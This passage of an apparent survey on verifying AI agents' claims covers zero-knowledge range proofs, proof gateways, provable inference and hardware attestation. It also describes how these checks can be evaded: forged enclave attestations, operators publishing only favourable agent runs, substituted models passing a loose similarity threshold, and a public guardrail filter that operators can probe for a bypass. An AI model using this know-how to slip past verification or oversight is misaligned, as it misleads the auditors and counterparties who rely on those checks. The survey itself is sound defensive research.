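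Mih writes that salts make the hidden fields unlinkable across verifiers. This is true of separate capsules, but the regulator and the insurer in the example receive the same capsule, with the same digests and identifier. This helps in an audit because the two can confirm that they are discussing the same event.

The draft also has trouble with the case that motivates it. Mih wants an operator to be able to prove that a control fired without revealing who initiated the action, but the underlying format requires the operator field. If the insurer doesn't receive that field, the check reports it as missing and returns an overall failure, even if the signature and every revealed field are correct. The insurer's software would have to read the detailed findings and make an exception. A later version could avoid this by accepting the digest as evidence that the field exists.

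Decoys also cause more problems in a history than on a card. A supplier reading a bank letter knows which fields it needs and can refuse a letter without them. An auditor reading a history often doesn't know how many facts there should be, so the auditor could mistake a hidden failure for a decoy. Mih recommends decoys for most fields but makes verifiers report how many rule results remain hidden. If the furniture maker reveals that its agent satisfied four rules but hides the result for a fifth, the insurer at least knows to ask about it.

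Sabey (2026) goes further, proposing selectively disclosable receipts. The issuer signs one commitment for each claim and each piece of evidence, and the verifier can always see how many there are and which ones the agent has withheld. This reveals the count that decoys would hide, but the tradeoff seems worthwhile for histories, because an auditor who cannot tell a withheld event from a decoy has little reason to trust the events the agent discloses.

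## The case for proving a statement and sending no data

With salted fields, the purchasing agent can answer only the questions that its bank foresaw. A zero-knowledge proof removes this limit. The bank signs one cryptographic commitment to the size of the credit line, and the agent can then prove to one supplier that the line is at least $1 million and to another that it is at least $1.2 million. The bank does no further work, and neither supplier sees the exact amount.

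The approach is most useful for claims that combine several hidden facts. Suppose the furniture maker has a credit line of $700,000 at one bank and $500,000 at another, so that neither bank alone can certify $1 million. If both banks use Pedersen commitments with the same G and H, the supplier can add the two commitments to get a commitment to $1.2 million. The agent then proves that this hidden total is at least $1 million, and the supplier learns neither figure. An agent could also prove that its model is one of five that passed an auditor's injection test, without naming the model. Customers would know that the model passed, and an attacker would still have five candidates to try.

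### A hidden attribute in a signed log

Malkapuram and colleagues propose storing such commitments as leaves in the Merkle tree that records an agent's history, so the agent can pair a zero-knowledge proof about a value with an inclusion proof. The log makes it harder to invent a better figure when a supplier asks, because the log's operator has already signed a root that covers the old one.

Malkapuram and colleagues describe the zero-knowledge part in a few lines in a list of security goals. The rest of the paper specifies hashes, signatures and inclusion proofs, and its long worked example, in which agents prepare a cloud provider's application for US government approval, uses only these. They don't choose a proof system, write out a statement for it to prove, or measure anything, and their log entry format has no field for a committed attribute. The idea is sound, but anyone who builds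 it will have to solve two problems that the paper doesn't discuss.

An ordinary inclusion proof reveals which leaf it concerns. If the purchasing agent uses the same leaf with two suppliers, the suppliers can match it even though the commitment hides the number. The agent can avoid this by proving in zero knowledge that some leaf under the signed root holds a value of at least $1 million, without revealing which one. The cryptocurrency Zcash hides payments in a similar way. This takes more computation, because the agent has to prove that it computed every hash on the path correctly, and a tree with a million leaves has 20 hashes per path. Proving one SHA-256 hash involves tens of thousands of multiplications, so designers prefer hash functions made for such proofs, such as Poseidon, which need a few hundred.

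The other problem is that an append-only log never drops an entry, so an outdated credit line still has a valid inclusion proof. The agent also has to prove that the entry is recent, as it would with a bank letter.

### How to prove that a hidden number is within a limit

Gopalakrishna has built a working system for this kind of proof. In his case study of the trading firm, the trading agent has to show the risk agent that a $7.35 million order is within the client's $10 million cap, without revealing the order's amount.

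The trading side commits to the amount v as C = vG + rH. The verifier knows the cap, so it can calculate cap × G − C by itself, which gives a commitment to the unused part of the cap, in this case $2.65 million. The prover then shows that v and cap − v both lie between 0 and 2³² − 1. Amounts are counted in cents, so this range extends to about $42.9 million.

Both checks are necessary because numbers in the group wrap around. In a toy version, amounts are in millions, the permitted range is 0 to 15, and numbers wrap around at 101:

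| Order v | 10 − v | Is v in range? | Is 10 − v in range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 12 | −2, which becomes 99 | Yes | No |
| 100 | −90, which becomes 11 | No | Yes |

Without the check on v, the order for $100 million would pass. In a group of realistic size, omitting the check would let an agent submit what is in effect a negative amount and use it to cancel out a real order in a total.

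Proving a minimum takes only one check. If the credit line minus $1 million is in range, the credit line must be at least $1 million, so the timber supplier's question takes less work to answer than the risk agent's.

The simplest way to prove that a number is in range is to write it in binary. In the toy version, 7 is 0111. The prover commits to each of the four bits and proves that each commitment contains a 0 or a 1. The verifier checks that the four commitments, multiplied by 8, 4, 2 and 1, add up to the commitment to 7. Four bits can't represent 99, so the order for $12 million fails.

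The prover must not reveal which bits are 0 and which are 1. A commitment to 0 has the form rH, and a commitment to 1 takes that form once the verifier subtracts G. For each bit, the prover gives two Schnorr proofs, one that the bit is 0 and one that it is 1, but can complete only one honestly. It fakes the other by picking the challenge first, just as the supplier could write a Schnorr transcript alone. The two challenges must add up to a hash of the exchange, so the prover can pick one but not both. The verifier sees two valid transcripts and can't tell which is fake.

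A proof of this kind for a 32-bit number takes 28.3 kilobytes. Bulletproofs, a method from 2018, reduces that to 608 bytes by treating all the bits as one list and repeatedly folding the list in half. Reducing 32 bits to one takes five folds. Each fold adds two elements to the proof, and every proof has nine others, for a total of 19 elements of 32 bytes each. Doubling the number of bits adds only one more fold, or 64 bytes.

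### The gateway around the proof

A valid proof is of little use if it answers the wrong question or belongs to another order. Gopalakrishna therefore puts a gateway between the two agents, which is a small program that contains no language model. The $7.35 million order passes through it as follows:

1. The risk agent asks for the check. The gateway issues a "context" with a nonce, the time, the names of both agents, the order number, and the name and version of the predicate.
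2. A proving program that runs next to the order database reads the amount and commits to it.
3. The program makes the range proof. The hash that produces the challenge covers the whole context.
4. The gateway checks the proof against the cap in its own registry.
5. The gateway adds an entry to a log and returns "allow".

Step 3 ties the proof to a single request. If someone attaches the proof to another order, the gateway calculates a different challenge and the check fails. This would also stop the dishonest leather dealer who forwarded the furniture maker's proof of credit to the timber supplier. The program can't prepare proofs in advance, because the nonce comes from the gateway.

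A governance team writes and signs the predicates. If agents could define their own, a compromised agent could register a cap of 2³¹ cents, about $21.5 million, and truthfully prove that a $12.5 million order complied with it. The gateway checks the team's signature when someone publishes a predicate and every time it reads one.

The gateway also has to refuse any order that arrives without a proof, since otherwise an agent with a bad order could leave the proof out. With that rule, an attacker who takes over the trading agent's language model can make it write anything, but can't get an order above the cap through the gateway. An unwanted order for $9.9 million would still pass, because it is under the cap.

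The log stores the commitment and a hash of the proof but not the amount. Each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so anyone who edits an old entry breaks the chain. An auditor who has the original proof can check it again years later in one or two milliseconds, without receiving the client's data.

Gopalakrishna designed the system mainly for agents inside one company, where a single governance team can decide which questions are legitimate. The furniture maker and the timber supplier share no such team. The supplier would write its own predicate and run its own gateway, and the furniture maker's agent would have to judge whether the question was reasonable. The proof would work the same way, but the two companies would first have to agree on a format and on the constants G and H. The proof also concerns the number in the commitment, which may differ from the one in the bank's records.

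### Speed, size and attempts to cheat

Some earlier work on agent proofs only simulated how long the proofs would take. The Aegis Protocol, for example, drew its proving times from a statistical distribution. Gopalakrishna ran real code on one virtual processor core with 4 GB of memory and reports medians from a single logged run. A 32-bit range proof took 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 milliseconds to check. The bit-by-bit method, which he wrote in about 300 lines of Python so that people could inspect it, took about three quarters of a second to make a proof and about the same to check it.

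The 6.2 milliseconds he gives for a threshold check covers only one range statement, and the cap needs two. The full check should therefore take about 12 milliseconds to prove and 2 to verify, and a single proof covering both statements would be 672 bytes. This is still fast enough for most uses, since he allows 10 to 50 milliseconds for a proof inside a tool call and at least 100 for a handoff between agents.

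A prover can also combine many statements into one proof. A combined proof for 16 statements of 64 bits takes 928 bytes, compared with 10,752 for separate proofs, and verifying it takes 13.7 milliseconds instead of 28.5. Making it takes 173 milliseconds, barely less than making 16 separate proofs. Combining therefore saves bandwidth and the verifier's time, for example when a firm proves a day's orders to an outside auditor, but it leaves a coarser audit trail because one result covers all the orders in the proof.

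Gopalakrishna also ran eleven experiments, most of them attempts to cheat, and the system behaved correctly in all of them. It refused to make a proof for a $12.5 million order. It rejected proofs with a single flipped bit, proofs replayed with another nonce or predicate version, and predicates that were unsigned or signed by the wrong person. It also detected an edited log entry. In one experiment, a dishonest prover committed to a "bit" of 2 and failed in all 2,000 random attempts to forge a proof that it was 0 or 1. A random forgery should succeed too rarely for 2,000 attempts to measure the odds. As Gopalakrishna acknowledges, the forgery test can reveal programming mistakes but does not establish security, which rests on the published mathematics. A further 19 checks tested the exchange over MCP and A2A.

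### Proving that an agent may act

The supplier also needs to know that the furniture maker has authorised the order. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, define a proof that a particular request from a particular agent satisfies a policy, without revealing the agent's private attributes. The purchasing agent could prove that a $900,000 order for oak is within its mandate without showing the supplier its $950,000 limit.

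Their definition ties the proof to the agent, the request, the context and the policy. If any of these were left out, someone could reuse the proof. For example, if the proof did not cover the request, an agent could use the approval for the oak to order something else.

Their prototype covers the agent, the request and one fixed policy, but not the context. It expresses the statement as 531 equations, called constraints, and proves them with Groth16, a method popular for its short proofs. Over 20 runs on an eight-core desktop computer, a proof took 352 milliseconds to make and 309 to verify, and was 805 bytes long. These times include starting the program from the command line, so they can't be compared directly with the gateway's.

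Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández use a SHA-256 hash to tie the proof to a request. Proving a SHA-256 hash takes tens of thousands of constraints, more than their prototype seems to have, so the prototype probably calculates the hash outside the proof. If so, a dishonest agent could satisfy the policy with one request and attach the hash of another.

Groth16 also needs a trusted setup, in which someone creates the system's keys from secret random numbers and then destroys those numbers. Anyone who kept them could forge proofs. Each new policy needs a new setup, so a furniture maker that revised its purchasing rules every month would have to repeat the setup each time. Bulletproofs don't need a trusted setup.

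Even a perfect proof of authorisation does not show that the agent then does what it asked permission to do. This hardly matters for the oak, because the supplier can compare the order it ships with the one in the proof. It matters more when the agent carries out the action itself, because it could prove that it is allowed to read one customer's file and then read another's. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández conclude that preventing this requires evidence from the moment of execution, which a proof made beforehand cannot include.

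*Authorization Without Disclosure* (Hasbini, 2026) proposes a broader design for audits. In Hasbini's example, a bank's compliance officer lets an agent forward urgent emails for 24 hours but forbids it to forward anything marked confidential. She signs a hash of these terms, and the terms stay sealed. For each action, the agent proves that the action was within the terms and the time window, and that nobody had revoked the permission. An auditor can later confirm that the agent kept to its limits without reading the emails or the terms.

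Hasbini rejects Groth16 because of its setup. He also rejects the Bulletproofs and Pedersen commitments that Gopalakrishna uses, because a large quantum computer could break them. He prefers proofs called STARKs, which rely on hash functions. They would be 100 to 200 kilobytes, at least 160 times the size of the gateway's proofs, and the full set of checks would take 40 to 60 milliseconds. His reference implementation is still under construction.

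The quantum threat is less serious for a credit check than he suggests. A Pedersen commitment hides its value perfectly, so even a quantum computer could not recover today's credit line from it. It could forge new proofs, but that would not affect an order the furniture maker had already paid for. The threat is greater for an audit log that people expect to rely on in 20 years, where the larger proofs may be justified.

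### Proving that two texts match

Customers may also want to know that an agent runs the model its operator declares. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes having a replay service run the declared model again on the same input and compare the two outputs character by character. A Groth16 proof shows an auditor that the share of matching characters is above a threshold, without revealing the prompt or either output. Generating the proof takes 174 milliseconds for 1,024 characters and 750 milliseconds for 4,096, and checking it takes 1.3 milliseconds. The proof convinces only the auditor it was made for, so the auditor cannot pass it on as evidence.

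The proof does not show which model wrote either text. An agent that controlled both could submit the same text twice, so the auditor has to trust the replay service.

The result also depends heavily on the threshold. Zhou sets it at 0.98 for computer code but only 0.10 for prose, because many models word their answers differently each time. In his experiments, outputs from different models matched at 0.114 on average. This is above his threshold for prose, so a substituted model would often pass, even though he describes 0.114 as well below the threshold. His experiments suggest that 0.146 would be a better threshold, though with a noticeable rate of errors.

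### Proving a whole model run

A zero-knowledge proof of the entire calculation would remove the need to trust a replay service, but it takes far more computation. Zhou puts the size of such a proof at about 10 billion constraints for a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 19,238 for matching two texts of 1,024 characters. Language models also work with rounded decimal numbers, while proof systems work with whole numbers that wrap around, so the proof must also cover every rounding step. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) estimates that the conversion often multiplies the work by 1,000 to 10,000.

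Gopalakrishna excludes such proofs from his system because they take about 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. That figure comes from zkLLM, a 2024 system, and is now out of date. For zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds, while *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports 33.6 seconds for 1,024 tokens. Even the faster run took 341 times as long as running the model without a proof.

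FlashProve has the best result so far. This prototype, presented in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), lets a provider commit to a model and prove that this model produced a given response. According to *Sable* (2026), which describes a competing system, FlashProve takes 0.56 trillionths of a second per active parameter and token, compared with 30.2 for zkLLM. Part of the difference is because FlashProve ran on a newer graphics processor. It proved a run of Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token, so the time for 1,024 tokens works out at just under ten seconds.

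| Statement | Source | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden 32-bit number is in range | Gopalakrishna | 6.2 milliseconds |
| Two hidden texts of 1,024 characters match | Zhou | 174 milliseconds |
| A request satisfies a fixed policy | Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández | 352 milliseconds, including start-up |
| Llama 4 Maverick processed 1,024 tokens | *Sable*, on FlashProve | Just under 10 seconds |
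| A 7-billion-parameter model processed 1,024 tokens | *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, on zkLLM | 33.6 seconds |

The machines range from one virtual processor core to data-centre graphics processors, so the table gives only a rough idea of the relative costs.

*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* called such proofs infeasible for interactive use, where people expect an answer in under a second. This is still true, but a supplier about to ship $900,000 of oak can wait ten seconds. The larger obstacle is the total amount of computing. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. If an agent calls its model 50 times with 20,000 tokens per call, it processes a million tokens, and the proofs would take more than two and a half hours at FlashProve's rate. The actual time would be longer, because each token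 takes more computing to prove as the text gets longer.

The model in the proof also differs from the model that customers use. Song (2026) explains in *FlashProve-Next* that FlashProve and similar systems prove a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while providers serve one that uses rounded decimals. The two can give different answers, especially in long texts or when two possible next words are almost equally likely. An honest provider may then be unable to prove the answer it gave.

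Song's alternative checks random samples of the real calculation and allows for rounding errors. If half of the work is wrong, the probability that 105 samples all miss it is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, small enough to defeat a provider that makes 2⁶⁴ attempts. But under the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the work and still pass. Lowering the share it could skip to 10% would require about 6.6 times as many samples. The prototype is also still slow, taking 450 seconds on one graphics card to produce a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

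The sampled check in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* is much faster. The provider needs 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a run, and the customer needs 12 milliseconds to check it. However, each check reveals some of the model's parameters and internal values, which is a problem for an operator that wants to keep its model secret. The customer also does not get a full cryptographic guarantee.

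### Claims that have no formula

A zero-knowledge proof needs a condition that a program can check on definite data, such as "the credit line is at least $1 million." An agent's honesty is not such a condition, because it depends on what the agent would do in situations that have not arisen, and nobody has a formula that separates an honest answer from a misleading one. Gopalakrishna's example of a condition that a program can't check this way is whether a message is appropriate for a client. Hasbini says that his design does not try to prove that an agent reasoned correctly or that nobody injected instructions into its input.

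Operators can instead prove something narrower:

| What the customer wants to know | What the agent could prove |
|---|---|
| The agent is honest | Its last 500 logged orders led to at most two upheld complaints |
| Its advice suits the client | A named judge model read the advice and approved it |
| It resists attacks | It blocked at least 95% of the attacks in a named auditor's test |
| It follows its instructions | The instructions it received match the hash that its user signed |

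Each of these leaves a risk. An agent could handle 500 small orders well and then cheat on a large one. NiyamAI, a system that Gopalakrishna discusses, lets an agent use a tool only after proof that a separate judge model ran correctly, but a correctly run judge can still make a bad decision. An agent can also receive the right instructions and ignore them.

The claim about complaints is also hard to prove because it depends on what the log does not contain. An inclusion proof can show that a complaint is in the log, but not that there are only two. The agent would have to prove that it had counted the complaints across all 500 orders, so the work grows with the length of the history. Even then, the count would leave out any complaint that nobody had logged.

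## The case for having hardware or a notary vouch for the agent

A zero-knowledge proof about a committed number does not show where the number came from, so a furniture maker with a real credit line of $600,000 could commit to $2.4 million instead. Gopalakrishna calls the missing property "source integrity" and considers its absence a bigger obstacle than the computation needed to make proofs.

In the earlier examples, the bank prevented this by signing the commitment. Few banks offer such a service, and most of the websites and databases that agents read don't offer one either. The best argument for hardware and notaries is that they can vouch for data from a source that doesn't take part in the scheme. The agent logs in as usual, and a party other than its operator confirms what the source returned.

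### Tying the number to the record

If the bank cooperates, Gopalakrishna would put the proving program inside the bank, next to the account database. The program sends out only the proof and a signed commitment. The purchasing agent never holds the figure, so an attacker who takes over the agent's language model can't extract it.

Alternatively, the bank can send the agent the figure, along with a signature over the figure and the random number used in the commitment. The agent then makes its own proofs. This is less secure, because the agent could leak the figure. Gopalakrishna says this option needs no changes at the source, but a bank that doesn't already sign its answers would have to start.

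If the bank won't sign anything, the furniture maker can run the proving program in an enclave, whose attestation shows which program read the figure. But a dishonest operator could try to pair a genuine attestation with a proof about some other number. Gopalakrishna therefore ties each to the other:

1. The supplier's gateway issues a nonce for this order.
2. The program in the enclave reads the credit line and commits to it.
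3. The program requests an attestation that includes a hash of the commitment, the predicate's name and version, the nonce and the order number.
4. The program makes the proof. The hash that produces the proof's challenge also covers the attestation.
5. The gateway checks the attestation's signature, program, nonce and hash, and then the proof.

If the design had the link in step 4 but not the one in step 3, the furniture maker could run the genuine program on its $600,000 account and keep the attestation. It could then write its own proof about $2.4 million that refers to this attestation. Both would pass, because the attestation would not include any commitment.

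With only the link in step 3, the proof would still pass next to a different attestation of the same commitment, or with none if the gateway treats attestations as optional. An auditor who later found the proof in a log could not be sure which program had read the figure. This is a smaller problem, and a gateway that requires an attestation from one named program gets most of its protection from step 3 alone.

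Gopalakrishna built this but tested it only with a mock attestation authority, whose signing key anyone can derive. His tests show that the gateway runs the checks in order and rejects mismatched parts, but not that the system is secure on real hardware. He has not measured the overhead of real attestations, each of which would add several kilobytes to a 608-byte proof. Rebuilding the program also changes its hash, so someone has to approve a new value after every update.

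The attestation also doesn't show what data the program received. Enclaves on Amazon's Nitro system have no network connection of their own, so all their data passes through the surrounding machine, which the furniture maker controls. To stop the furniture maker from supplying a fake bank page, the program must open an encrypted connection to the bank from inside the enclave, and the information it uses to recognise the bank must be part of the attested program. The furniture maker can then block the bank's answer but not change it. Gopalakrishna specifies this arrangement but has not built it.

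### Enclaves, proxies and notaries

Many agents don't run their own model. Instead, a small program on the operator's machine sends requests to a model provider and other web services. Grigor and colleagues designed VET for this case. They assume that the web services answer honestly, but they don't trust the operator, because developers have impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

VET lets each part of an agent use a different method of proof. Three methods rely on hardware or a notary:

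| Method | What it vouches for | Best suited to | Whom the supplier must trust | Estimated time, compared with no proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local enclave | Which program or model ran | Models and tools that the operator runs itself | The chip's maker and the enclave | 1 to 1.3 times |
| Enclave proxy | What a web service replied | Public data, such as prices | The same, plus the web service | About the same |
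| Notarised transcript | What a web service replied | Logins, prompts and other secrets | The notary and the web service | 2 to 5 times |

A local enclave is of little use to an agent that rents its model from a company such as OpenAI, because OpenAI would have to run the model in an enclave and pass on the attestation. An enclave proxy avoids this by relaying the agent's requests and attesting to the replies. But the proxy handles both unencrypted, so if the agent logged in to its bank through it, anyone who broke into the enclave could read the password.

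### A notarised session

Secure websites use a protocol called TLS, in which the two sides agree on secret keys. Since both hold the same keys, the furniture maker could write a fake reply from its bank and encrypt it exactly as the bank would. A recording of the session therefore proves nothing to the timber supplier. Notarisation solves this by splitting the customer's keys between the agent and a notary until the session is over. A check of the credit line would go like this:

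1. The agent connects to the bank. The agent and the notary carry out the customer's side of the connection together.
2. The agent logs in and asks for the credit line.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the transcript, which it cannot read.
4. The agent sends the supplier the signed commitment and the parts of the transcript it wants to reveal, leaving out the password and account number.
5. The supplier checks the notary's signature, confirms that the other side was the bank, and checks the revealed parts against the commitment.

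| Party | What it learns | What it does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| The furniture maker, as host | The whole conversation | The notary's share of the keys while the session is open |
| The notary | That a session took place, when, and roughly how much data passed | The contents, or which bank it was |
| The supplier | The bank's name and the parts that the agent reveals | The rest of the conversation |
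| The bank | That its customer asked for the credit line | That a notary took part |

The bank doesn't have to change anything, and it doesn't find out that a supplier is checking its customer's credit. But if the agent reveals the line of the reply that contains the credit limit, the supplier sees the full $2.4 million. To avoid this, the agent would have to hide that line and add a zero-knowledge proof that the limit is large enough. The notary would still vouch for where the number came from.

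A notary that colludes with the furniture maker can help it forge any conversation. The identity document contains the notary's public key, but the operator writes that document, so the supplier has to check that the notary is independent. Grigor and colleagues suggest using a public notary, splitting the job among several organisations, or running the notary in an enclave. Using an enclave for a notary is safer than using one for a proxy, because a notary never holds the unencrypted conversation and so cannot leak it.

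### What notarisation costs

Grigor and colleagues timed calls to five commercial models from a Google Cloud machine, with their own notary about five milliseconds away. Every request was 500 bytes and every reply one kilobyte. They compared direct calls with calls through an enclave proxy and with notarised calls, in conversations of up to 32 messages:

| Model | Direct | Enclave proxy | Notarised, first message | Notarised, 32nd message |
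|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.2 s | 2.3 s | 3.3 s | 7.3 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s | 6.6 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 s | 4.7 s | 5.3 s | 8.9 s |
| Ministral 3B | 0.8 s | 0.8 s | 1.3 s | 5.9 s |
| Ministral 8B | 0.9 s | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | 6.0 s |

A message reportedly takes typically less than three times as long as a direct call. This fits the first message, which took 1.2 to 1.8 times as long, but by the 32nd message the ratio ranged from 1.9 to 7.9, and only Claude Sonnet was still below three. For Claude Haiku, a 32-message conversation took 136 seconds, about 2.4 times as long as 32 direct calls.

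The overhead grows because the agent resends the entire conversation with each message, and the time to set up a notarised channel depends on how much data it can carry. A single channel with room for six messages took 9.8 seconds to set up. Grigor and colleagues reduced the initial wait to 1.5 seconds by using a new channel for each message and preparing the next channel during the current message. Moving the notary into an enclave made the 32-message conversation 12% slower.

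These test messages were short. The notary could handle 64 kilobytes in each direction. It is not unusual for an agent to send a request of 20,000 tokens, which is about 80 kilobytes of English text. Checking a credit line takes only a few short messages, so notarisation is much better suited to that than to a long session with a language model.

Grigor and colleagues also built a trading agent called VeriTrade. It reads prices from CoinGecko and betting odds from Polymarket, uses Claude Haiku to decide what to do, and trades on a cryptocurrency exchange. The prices and odds are public, so an enclave proxy attests to them. Calls to the model contain a secret access key and possibly secret instructions, so VeriTrade notarises them. In 20 runs of each version, a decision took 5.8 seconds with notarised model calls and 4.2 seconds with proxied ones, a difference that hardly matters for an agent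 that trades only occasionally.

Anyone can check that a published trade came from the declared model and data. But the operator could run VeriTrade ten times, get ten genuine decisions, and publish only the one it liked. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not prevent this.

### What vouching itself gives away

VET keeps the transcript private but makes the agent's configuration public. Grigor and colleagues give a sample identity document for a trading agent:

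| Entry | Sample value | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Test attacks on that exact version |
| Address of the model | OpenAI's public interface | See which company receives the agent's prompts |
| Code that writes requests and reads replies | Two hashes | Recognise the same code in another agent, or notice an update |
| Tool | A price feed from CoinGecko | See what data the agent trades on, and try to influence it |
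| Proof methods | A notary's key, and a committee of seven for the prices | See whom to trust, or whom to corrupt |

An operator that adopts VET can therefore disclose more to the public than it does on an A2A card, which doesn't have to name the model. If the furniture maker used VET, its document would also name its bank. The company could disclose less by writing a separate document for the credit check that lists only the bank connection and a short comparison program, because the supplier doesn't need to know which model negotiates the price.

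An attestation can also reveal identifying information because it contains a hash of the attested program, called its measurement. If the program is public, anyone can compute the measurement of each release and see which one an agent runs. If the program is private, outsiders can't look up the measurement, but two suppliers who receive the same one can guess that they are dealing with the same company.

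A private program's measurement is also less useful to an honest verifier. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, stresses that an enclave runs whatever code it receives. So the supplier knows that a particular program produced the answer, but not whether that program read the bank account.

### Attesting a property instead of a program

In 2004 Sadeghi and Stüble argued that a verifier cares about what a program does, not which program it is. They proposed property-based attestation, which lets a machine show that the software it runs has a required property. In one version, an inspector publishes a list of approved programs and the machine proves that it runs one of them, without revealing which. However, somebody has to inspect every program on the list, and the owner of secret code may not allow that inspection.

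*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) replaces the inspector with public software running in enclaves. One enclave compiles the secret code and attests that source code with hash S produces a program with measurement M. Another enclave tests the same code and attests that code with hash S passed. When the furniture maker's program presents measurement M, the supplier can trace M to S and S to the test result without seeing any code. Imamura's prototype covers only the testing step, for short Python scripts.

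A developer could run many tests and show only the favourable results, so Imamura advises verifiers to specify which tests they require. The supplier still receives M. The older protocols hide which approved program is running, but someone has to inspect the program. Imamura's design keeps the code secret but reveals its measurement.

The same approach works for language models. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), a model's owner and an auditor each send encrypted files to an enclave. The owner can't see the test questions and the auditor can't see the model. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score with a hash of the model. When customers later use the model, another enclave checks that it has the same hash and attaches an attestation to each reply. The hash check matters because an attacker could swap a model's weights after someone has measured them,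 as *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) warns.

Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors because their enclaves could not use graphics processors. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor without an enclave, and cost about 48 times as much per token.

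Newer hardware has removed most of this penalty. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) used an Intel processor and an NVIDIA graphics processor that both support attestation. For three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, attesting a score on a general-knowledge test added 1% to 2.5% to the running time when the test data fitted in protected memory, and 8% to 11% when it did not. The baseline was the same protected hardware without the attestation measurements. Attesting a single reply from the largest model raised the time from 15 seconds to 43, mainly because the system had to hash 15 gigabytes of weights. Over a session of 50 prompts, the overhead fell to about 13%.

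The evidence includes the score and a hash of the model, but not the weights. This protects a secret model well, but it does not hide the name of an unmodified open-weight model such as Llama 3.1, because anyone can download the model, compute its hash and compare. An operator that also wants to hide the name could have a public program check the score and the hash inside the enclave, and attest only that the model passed.

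*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar arrangement for safety filters. The enclave measures only a public program that contains the filter, and the operator then loads its private agent into that program. Every operator that uses the filter gets the same measurement, so the attestation reveals nothing about the agent inside. In the paper's tests, the enclave made generating and filtering replies 25% to 38% slower.

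The attestation shows that the filter ran, but it doesn't show that the agent is safe. One of the tested filters caught only 54% of unsafe messages, and a dishonest operator can study the public filter until they find a way around it.

Some properties are too vague for a fixed test. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), a language model inside an enclave reads the private code and answers the verifier's questions about it. A limit on the number of questions keeps the verifier from reconstructing the code. The answers are only as good as the model that gives them, and sending the questions to a stronger model outside the enclave exposes some of the code to that model's provider.

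### Hiding which chip signed

The signature on an attestation may identify the machine even if the program's measurement reveals nothing. Direct anonymous attestation, which Brickell, Camenisch and Chen published in 2004, prevents this. The manufacturer certifies a secret key inside each chip, and the chip proves in zero knowledge that its key is certified without showing the certificate. Two suppliers who compare attestations can't tell whether the same chip signed both.

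Intel used a related scheme for its first enclaves, but its newer attestations come with a certificate specific to each machine. The certificate is a fairly weak clue in a cloud data centre, because many customers may use the same machine, but a much better one if the furniture maker runs a single server in its own office.

Anonymity also makes a stolen key more dangerous. Someone who extracts the key from one chip could vouch for a thousand fake agents, and verifiers could not tell that the attestations all came from the same chip. The manufacturer can block a stolen key once it has a copy, but a careful thief would never publish the key.

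### What the hardware attacks mean

Stealing such a key has become cheap. Imamura cites TEE.fail, an attack disclosed in 2025 that requires physical access to the machine and extracted attestation keys from current processors using equipment costing less than $1,000. According to a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forged attestation passed at Intel's highest trust level. Intel and AMD both consider such attacks outside the scope of their products' protection.

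Researchers published more attacks in September 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) forges attestations on Intel's confidential virtual machines with a small device that takes minutes to install. *Mior* (XCA, 2026) lets whoever controls the host software forge attestations on AMD's equivalent without physical access. *SKYFALL* extracts data from protected machines on AMD processors, which is a particular danger for enclave proxies that handle passwords.

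Who controls the machine matters most to the timber supplier. A furniture maker that wants $900,000 of oak on false credit has good reason to spend $1,000 forging an attestation, so the supplier should give little weight to one from a server in the furniture maker's office. The two-way link between proof and attestation doesn't prevent this forgery, because anyone with the chip's key can sign an attestation for any commitment.

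Imamura recommends running the enclaves at a neutral company, such as a cloud provider, where neither side can reach the hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also notes that guarded data centres resist physical attacks better, and proposes that organisations endorse machines in addition to the chip's own attestation. These measures are sensible, but they give up part of the purpose of enclaves, which was to let customers avoid trusting the company running the machine. After *Mior*, the supplier has to trust the cloud provider's staff and software as well as the chip.

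Attestation may not show which machine is at the other end. *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (SC Media, 2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine. A furniture maker could check that an enclave proxy is genuine and then unknowingly send its bank password to the compromised machine.

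Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers. A forger would then have to break every system whose attestation the verifier requires. But each system also receives a copy of the secret data, so an attacker could steal the data by breaking only one of them.

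## Can withheld facts be inferred from how an agent behaves?

Several of the schemes so far hide which model or harness an agent runs. But the other side can still study how the agent clicks, writes and sends messages. Fingerprinting means inferring an agent's model or harness from its behaviour, text or traffic. If fingerprinting works well, an operator gains little by hiding its model.

### Watching an agent browse

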